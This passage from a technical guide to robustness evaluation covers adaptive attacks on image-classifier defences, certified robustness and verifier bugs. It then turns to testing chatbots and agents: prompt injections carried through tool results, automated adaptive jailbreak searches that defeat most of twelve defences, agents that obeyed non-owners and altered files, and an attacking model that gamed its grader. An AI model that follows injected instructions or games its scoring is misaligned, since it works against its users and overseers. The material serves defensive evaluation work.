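This value is how much further the loss would rise if the gradient at the current image stayed the same across the whole perturbation set. A value near zero means the attack has converged. A large value means the gradient indicates that the attack could still increase the loss. In the masked run, this value rose sharply while accuracy under ten-step descent barely changed.

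The absence of all five warning signs is weaker evidence than it seems. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. Its inventors had checked for the signs and found none. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, the network kept 60.60% accuracy against ordinary projected gradient descent. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%. The same network without noise scored 50.94%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

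### Attacks designed for one defence

The first step in designing an adaptive attack is to work out why existing attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues did this for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere. With adversarial training added, the defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its developers' white-box attack. Pictures designed to fool a different network cut that to 67%, so the black-box attack was more effective than the white-box one.

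Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when running the network forwards but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. In its simplest form, for a defence $g$ that cleans up a picture without changing it much, the attacker computes the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

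$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u))\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

Randomised defences need a different repair. One of the nine resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues simply averaged the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_i$,

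$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x)),$$

and accuracy dropped to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten. The sticker attack on road signs averaged over photographs for the same reason.

Testing practice improved after this. Almost no defence papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen recent defences it examined, using existing tools. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

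One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The slightest change to the picture can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps and each gradient is valid only in a minute region. The defence's developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture to recover the overall slope, and their attack cut accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack, the standard suite, had left accuracy at 18.50% on what appears to be another network with the same defence. That was enough to refute the 50.0% claim, but it did not show that the defence provided almost no robustness.

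The k-Winners Take All paper relied on attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the model, which it treated as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, even if the true figure is much lower.

Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect altered pictures by adding random noise to each input and raising an alarm if the class scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector was picking up the abnormally high confidence in the wrong answer that projected gradient descent produces. It was also picking up attacks that minimise the change to the picture, because these stop so close to a decision boundary that a little noise changes the answer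 back.

An attacker who knows this can avoid both. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture $x_t$ of another class and searched for an altered picture $x'$ with the same scores as $x_t$, by minimising $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$. This always fooled the classifier, and a detector with one source of noise caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, the detector caught none and was more likely to flag a harmless picture than an attack.

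### Purification by diffusion models

Many defences, called purification defences, try to clean a picture before classifying it. The most promising seemed to be those that use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming picture to drown out the attacker's change, the diffusion model removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier classifies the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the reported robust accuracy of the original system, DiffPure, as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

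That figure was hard to check because a white-box attack needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which *ADBM* (2024) explains is difficult to compute within memory limits. Computing the gradient as if the purifier did nothing works well enough for blurring or JPEG compression. But diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean pictures, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows, so the resulting gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

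The defence's randomness also makes attacks harder, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from this effect. In tests that took away that protection, the purifiers removed little of the attacker's change, even though they were designed to remove it.

In 2025, Kassis and colleagues repeated the evaluation with correct gradients and enough random draws. *Auto-ART* describes the result as a collapse, even for versions that purify a picture several times and take a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack from the same work, DiffBreak, reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This attack makes smooth, natural-looking changes with no fixed norm limit, so the 0.0% can't be compared directly with DiffPure's 70.64%. It is still strong evidence that the purifiers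 cannot remove attacks in general.

*TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which held up far better against DiffBreak. But Kassis and colleagues designed that attack for the standard purifiers, and a new defence deserves little credit until someone has tried hard to break it specifically. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of proposed defences that adaptive attacks later broke. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that survived, with the limits described earlier.

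### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that builds an attack for each defence out of reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. The tool is a useful improvement on a fixed suite like AutoAttack, but it can only recombine techniques that someone has already identified.

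Language-model agents could in principle read a new defence and devise an attack on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 75 defences and asked for altered versions of 1,000 pictures within a set budget. An agent broke a defence if it pushed accuracy below half its level on the unaltered pictures. Twenty-four of the defences came from a self-study course that had rewritten published methods as tidy exercises, and the other 51 were real research code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 9 of the 51 research defences, though the paper elsewhere gives the second count as 6.

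Much of this gap came from ordinary software problems. The agent with the best record on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow programming library. Human experts also struggle to get defences running. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. But the agents also lacked skill in attacking, since they never found the right repair when they encountered masked gradients.

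In the final version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. A combination of agents reached 87% and 37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so an assessor should treat the rates as a minimum for what an attacker can automate. In the paper's first version, an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so an agent is well worth trying. If the agent breaks the defence, the claim of robustness has failed, but an unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence for the claim because the cause may just be an old software library.

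### Combining three attacks on a road-sign classifier

In this invented example, the developer of a road-sign classifier claims that it resists changes of up to 8/255 to digital pictures. A tester runs three attacks on 1,000 pictures: projected gradient descent, an adaptive attack written for this classifier, and a random search that uses no gradients.

| Attack | Pictures still read correctly |
|---|---|
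| None | 940 |
| Projected gradient descent | 620 |
| Adaptive attack | 600 |
| Random search | 650 |
| Best of the three for each picture | 540 |

The accuracy to report is 54%, because the classifier is correct on only 540 pictures under all three attacks. A white-box attacker can try all three on a copy of the classifier and submit whichever altered picture succeeds. The average across the three attacks is higher, at 623 pictures or about 62%, but it describes an attacker who picks one attack at random for each picture and never checks whether it worked. Even an attacker who had to use the same attack on every picture would choose the adaptive one, which reduces accuracy to 60%.

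If $a(x_i)$ is the picture that attack $a$ produces from picture $x_i$, the tester should report the left side of this inequality:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the left side is 54% and the right side is 60%.

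The tester can't work out the 540 from the three separate totals. The attacks break 320, 340 and 290 of the 940 pictures that the classifier first read correctly. If the attacks overlapped as much as possible, 600 pictures would survive all three, but if they overlapped as little as possible, none would, because the totals add up to 950. A report that gives only the totals is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 60%, so an assessor should ask for the results for each picture.

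Those records also allow a finer check for gradient masking. Random search did worse overall than both gradient attacks, as it should. But if it had been the only attack to succeed on 50 of the pictures, the gradient attacks would be missing errors that random search can find, and the adaptive attack would need more work.

The 54% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The tester has found errors on 460 pictures, 60 of them unaltered and 400 altered. For each of the other 540, the tester knows only that three attacks failed to find an error. A fourth attack might succeed on some or all of these, which would lower the figure, but no further attack can raise it. The tester should also state the denominator, because the same 540 pictures are 57.4% of those that the classifier read correctly before the attacks.

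### Reporting the budget

Robust accuracy means little unless we know how thoroughly the attack searched. The original evaluation of k-Winners Take All used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps with no restarts, although Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts can often cut accuracy by ten points or more. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of thoroughness, because the loss soon stops rising if the search is badly tuned. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack fools the model on more images. They also recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the permitted change, and increasing that size until the rate reaches 100%. If the curve levels off before that, the attack needs fixing.

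For the road-sign classifier, a usable report might read as follows, again with invented settings:

The classifier read 940 of 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly. At most 540 of the 1,000 (54%) withstand a white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. We ran both gradient attacks for 200 steps with ten restarts, and random search for 5,000 queries per picture. Doubling these limits did not make the classifier misread any more pictures. When we allowed larger pixel changes, every attack reached 100% success. One specialist, who had the full code and parameters, spent two weeks on the adaptive attack. We did not test stickers, rotation or changes in lighting.

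## Proving that no attack of a given size succeeds

Failed attacks cannot show that the 540 surviving road-sign pictures are safe, but a proof can. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within the perturbation set alters the model's output, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which someone has such a proof. Some robust pictures will lack a proof because nobody managed to find one, so

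$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Work on certificates, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), often reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack. Certificates are mainly produced in two ways. One method bounds the values the network computes over the whole perturbation set at once. The other runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added and draws a statistical conclusion from the answers.

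### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network that reads two pixels with brightness levels $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 8$. It has two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU):

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 11.5.$$

Here $m$ is the correct class's lead over the only other class, so the model's answer is right as long as $m$ is positive. For the unaltered pixels, $m = 18 - 2 - 11.5 = 4.5$.

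Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to one level. Then $x_1$ lies between 9 and 11 and $x_2$ between 7 and 9, so $h_1$ is at least 16 and $h_2$ is at most 4. The lead is therefore at least 16 − 4 − 11.5 = 0.5, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

With a budget of two levels, the same method gives $h_1 \ge 14$ and $h_2 \le 6$, so $m \ge -3.5$, which doesn't settle whether an attack can succeed. The bound is too pessimistic because $h_1$ reaches 14 only if $x_1 = 8$ and $h_2$ reaches 6 only if $x_1 = 12$, so the two can't happen together. The method misses this because it computes each neuron's interval separately, even though both neurons take the same pixels as input.

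Linear bounds keep track of it. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ now lies between −2 and 6, and over that range $h_2$ never exceeds the straight line $0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 1.5$. Substituting the line for $h_2$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 13,$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 6$, where it equals −0.5. That is much closer, but still not a proof.

The last step splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $m = 2x_2 - 11.5$, which is at least 0.5. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $m = x_1 + x_2 - 11.5$, which is at least 2.5. The lead is positive in both cases, so the network withstands every change of up to two levels. With three levels, the attacker can submit $(10, 5)$, for which $m = -1.5$, so the guarantee does not hold for changes of that size.

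### Branch and bound

Each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give more than a billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. In practice, branch-and-bound tools avoid most of the cases by splitting on one neuron at a time, computing a linear bound for each half, and dropping any half whose bound is already positive.

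The leading tool of this kind, alpha-beta-CROWN, is partly named after two ways of tightening the bounds. A ReLU needs a line below it as well as one above, and the slope of the lower line can vary within limits. The alpha step tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The beta step uses the assumption that defines the case being examined. In the second case above, the bound of 2.5 came from $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 6$, which contradicts the assumption that $x_1 < x_2$. Within that case, $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ is never positive for $\beta \ge 0$, so adding it to $m$ cannot raise the value, and any lower bound on the sum also holds for $m$. With $\beta = 1$, the sum is $2x_1 - 11.5$, and the bound rises from 2.5 to 4.5.

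Such proofs still take a lot of computing time for image classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for two CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. A verification tool certified 66.04% of the pictures for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.58%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The wider network's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and it may well be more robust than the narrower one.

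Both networks had also been through certified training, which minimizes a loss computed from the bounds instead of from attacked images. Without such training, proofs are much harder to get. Brau and colleagues point out that even when a network is hard to fool, there may be no practical way to prove it.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can also build the bound into the network. If a change of length $r$ in the input never moves the list of class scores by more than $Lr$, the network has Lipschitz constant $L$. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, so the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

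$$R = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the numerator is the lead of the highest score over the second highest. This certificate costs a single run of the network.

Ordinary networks also have such a constant, but multiplying the layers' constants, which is the easy way to estimate it, usually gives a number so large that the certificates are useless. A large lead alone does not protect a network. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Designers keep the constant at 1 mostly by using layers that rotate their input without stretching it.

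In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. Earlier ones had gained little from extra size, but these kept improving on ImageNet as they grew.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. It replaces the classifier $f$ with a vote: the smoothed classifier's answer is the class that $f$ gives most often when each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the vote. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the radius as

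$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Adding a change $\delta$ to the input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by $\delta$. The shifted distribution overlaps the original, so a small change can lower the winning class's share of the vote only slightly. In the worst case, the share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lower bound on $p$ of $\underline{p} = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16.

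The program estimates the share because nobody can compute it exactly. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), it first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely most common class, then classifies 10,000 fresh copies and counts how many agree. It uses fresh copies because the first 100 would be biased towards the class they selected. From the count, the program computes a lower bound on the share that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains.

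The number of copies limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same answer. If all $N$ agree, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/N}$:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Ten times as much computing adds only about 0.3 to the radius at the end of the table. Using the lower bound also reduces the radius when the vote is not unanimous. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, $\underline{p}$ is about 0.9865 rather than 0.99, and the radius drops from 1.16 to 1.11.

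A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. A certificate of radius 1.16 therefore doesn't cover every change within the usual budget of 8/255 per value. It does cover every change of up to 5/255 per value, as well as turning a single value from black to white, which exceeds the 8/255 budget. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would require about 27,000 noisy copies of the picture, all given the same label.

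More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to classify. Sun and colleagues found that the best noise level varies considerably from picture to picture, so they trained a second network to choose it. Their proof requires the chosen level to stay the same throughout the certified region, so they smooth the second network as well and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their error probabilities add. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods of this kind, and the method needed about 60% more computing than ordinary smoothing.

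Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, as did the purification defences that adaptive attacks broke. Their certificate doesn't depend on how well the denoiser resists attack, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single black box. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who deploys the classifier without the vote doesn't have one.

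### How much researchers can certify

| Test and attacker's budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
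| ImageNet, Euclidean 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks with a limited Lipschitz constant as the undisputed leaders at that budget, so 35.49% is not the overall record. It is less than half of the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack, and the certified network also loses far more clean accuracy. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure how much robustness the proofs miss.

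On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing does better than the Lipschitz approach. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45.0% for a smoothing method from 2020, twice the figure in the table, and notes that methods using diffusion models do better still. However, smoothing requires thousands of model runs per picture, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. With an error probability of 0.001 each, 410 certificates would include at most 0.41 false ones on average.

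All these radii are small. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a Euclidean change of length 1 spread evenly over all values shifts each one by less than one brightness level.

### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain errors. The annual verification competition therefore gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. In July 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track contained 3,373 claims about networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN won, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182, with one penalty. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 56 fewer claims and had no penalties, although its makers had Claude, mostly Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

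Three tools proved or refuted all 186 claims about small five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about networks that classify road signs. The winning tool refuted 36 and left nine undecided.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and no other finds a counterexample, the proof counts as correct. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every claim in a set about vision transformers, and these later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for such errors by training 26 small networks with 206 planted mistakes. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the perturbation set by a tiny margin, and to classify everything around them correctly. They kept only those mistakes that escaped AutoAttack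 and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. (These are also 206 cases in which a very thorough attack failed on a model that was not robust.)

Any proof of robustness at a planted mistake is false, and three well-known tools produced such proofs. On one network, alpha-beta-CROWN "proved" all nine false claims because a package it shared with another verifier, NeuralSAT, computed wrong bounds without warning when the network's averaging windows overlapped. The package's developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's 2023 version accepted at least 90% of the false claims about vision transformers, and the exact cause is still unknown.

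The competition has since adopted this kind of test. In the 2025 edition, every claim in the set used for it was false, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any reported proof as a likely bug. But teams can choose which sets their tools enter. In 2026, a tool called ACT was credited with proving all 200 claims in a vision-transformer set where the winner proved 123. ACT may use a better method, but its team did not enter it in the set with planted mistakes, and Marabou's error also showed up as a sudden perfect score.

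A correct certification algorithm can still give wrong results when it runs, because proofs assume exact numbers and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a digit test set, yet attacks found far more adversarial inputs within the certified distance than those certificates allowed. A common way of estimating a Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certified radius too large. The competition tightened its rules because its earlier allowance for rounding could make a proof and a counterexample to the same claim both count as correct.

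### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover stickers or rotation. Verifiers can handle some other changes, but often only tiny ones. One set in the competition covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

Each certificate also covers only one input, so an operator can't tell from a certified accuracy of 41% on a test set which new pictures are safe. Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds can provide a radius for each new picture as it arrives, but exact verification is usually too slow for that.

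A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, if the model is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every small change. On a test set, the tester can exclude such cases by comparing the answers with the labels, provided the labels are right. Once the model is in use, there are no labels to check against, and it may misread a sign even when the certified radius is large.

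### The road-sign classifier again

The tester now gives a verifier the 540 pictures that survived all three attacks, with the same budget of 8/255 and a limit of ten minutes per picture. Suppose it proves that the classifier classifies 410 of them correctly under any perturbation within that budget. This figure is optimistic, given the competition's results on road signs.

| Pictures | What the tester knows |
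|---|---|
| 460 | The classifier misreads the picture, or an altered version of it. |
| 410 | No permitted change makes the classifier misread it. |
| 130 | No attack succeeded and no proof finished. |

Robust accuracy on these 1,000 pictures therefore lies between 41% and 54%. The 13-point gap represents 130 pictures whose robustness is still unknown. Reporting the midpoint as an estimate would be a mistake, because there is no evidence that half of them are robust. Further attacks or a longer verification run could narrow the range, so the tester should spend any remaining time on these pictures. Someone who needs a guarantee against this attacker can rely only on the 41%.

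The tester can also check the verifier with little extra work by running it on some of the 400 pictures on which the attacks succeeded. If the verifier reports a proof for any of them, it has a bug, and all 410 certificates are in doubt.

### How far certificates for language models have come

Very little of this works yet for language models. They are built on transformers, networks that rely on attention, which weights each word's representation by comparing it with the others. Because attention multiplies the input by itself, its sensitivity has no fixed upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. Some replacements for attention do have limited sensitivity, but so far researchers have mainly used them to stabilize training.

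Text also needs its own measure of change. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text classifiers that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, and certifies that the classification will not change within a given number of these edits. This could suit a spam filter when spammers misspell words to evade it, but it is little use against jailbreaks written from scratch.

The text problems in the competition show that a proof may cover only part of a system and only some of the possible attacks. In one set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The claims cover boxes in a 30-dimensional space, each just large enough to contain the generated rewordings of one sentence. The winner settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418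 and refuting 662. But a refutation may rest on a point that corresponds to no sentence, and an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which processes the attacker's words before the small network classifies them.

Smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it doesn't depend on how the model works inside. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a detector built on a language model, adding noise to numerical features of network traffic. The detector chooses from a fixed list of answers, so the program can count votes among them. Measured robustness was up to 30 points above certified accuracy, which the study attributes to conservative bounds from only 200 samples. The attacks may also have been too weak, since the researchers had developed them on a different model.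 Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents SmoothLLM, a randomised defence against jailbreaks, and measures its benefit by how often attacks succeed.

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful help would require a precise definition of harmful help and a perturbation set containing everything a user might type, and nobody has either. Proving something about the system around the model, such as which addresses an email assistant can write to, is more realistic. To assess the model's own answers, an assessor still has to rely on attacks.

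## Testing language models and agents

A tester can attack a chatbot much like the road-sign classifier, but parts of the procedure have to change. Users may type anything, so there is no natural set of perturbations to search, and the tester has to start from a list of things the model must not do. Text is also discrete. A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so a gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacement would help. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known gradient attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

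A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a chatbot can respond to a request in many acceptable ways, and people may disagree about whether a response is harmful. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, its developer, Anthropic, replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, SecurityWeek reported.

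An agent may do harm through its actions rather than its text. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers tried to mislead agents through impersonation, social engineering and injected instructions. Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, altered files and used computing resources without limit. A tester who reads only the agent's final message could miss all of this, so the test also has to record what happened to the files, mailboxes and accounts.

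### Choosing goals and scoring an injection

Testing for jailbreaks requires a collection of harmful requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 requests in 55 subcategories, from phishing to medical misinformation. Each subcategory contains between 28 and 599 requests, so the overall success rate depends mostly on the large ones, and a serious weakness in a small one could barely affect it.

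Testing an agent against prompt injections requires pairs of tasks, one that the user wants done and one that the attacker wants done. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for agents, provides these pairs in simulated settings such as an office, a travel service and a messaging system. While working on the user's task, the agent calls a tool whose result contains the attacker's text. When the agent stops, a program separately checks whether it has carried out the attacker's task and whether it has completed the user's.

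Suppose an agent goes through 100 such runs. In 60 it completes only the user's task, in 15 only the attacker's, in 10 both, and in 15 neither. The attack success rate is then 25%, and the agent completes the user's task in 70% of runs. If an attack counts only when the agent also completes the user's task, so that the user notices nothing, the success rate falls to 10%. Nasr and colleagues used this stricter rule in their human contest, but their main results count every run in which the agent completed the attacker's task. For the earlier claim about the email assistant, the figure to use would be 25%, because a leak counts whether or not the user also gets the summary.

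The tester then runs the cheapest attacks first.

### Known attacks as a first filter

A static test takes little effort, and a model that fails it needs no further testing until the developer has fixed it. Passing, however, is only weak evidence of robustness. In the AgentDojo tests of Nasr and colleagues, the benchmark's standard injection never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

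Franco found a similar contrast for jailbreaks. Against Claude Opus 4.8, fixed disguises such as ciphers, encodings and role-play succeeded in 0.17% of attempts (80 of 46,956), while an adaptive search succeeded for 8.52% of the requests. These rates overstate the difference, because the first counts each request six times, once per disguise. Even if all 80 successes involved different requests, the disguises succeeded for only 1.0% of the 7,826 requests.

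Developers sometimes report results for a single known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That result is useful evidence that Anthropic has dealt with this technique, but an attacker who sees it fail will try another.

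### Letting software adapt the attack

Most automated attacks on language models repeat four steps. They propose hostile texts, score how close each came to the goal, select the promising ones, and use these to guide the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues used three automated versions of this loop, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also used human attackers.

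In the evolutionary search, a language model reads earlier attempts and the target's responses, then writes eight new candidates. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, which distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts where a plain "failed" would not. The program keeps a varied collection of the best candidates and repeats the process for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model gets five tries per session. After 32 sessions on the same case, the program adjusts that model's parameters to make successful texts more likely.

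The search may also exploit flaws in the score. One attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times because this made the defended model more likely to echo it. The attack scored well but was little evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked by hand that their successful attacks had not exploited the scoring.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

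Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four kinds. Some add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.

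The remaining two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and raises an alarm if the incoming text stops the model from repeating it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction for them probably came from the outside text.

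Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For the seven defences below, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
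| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
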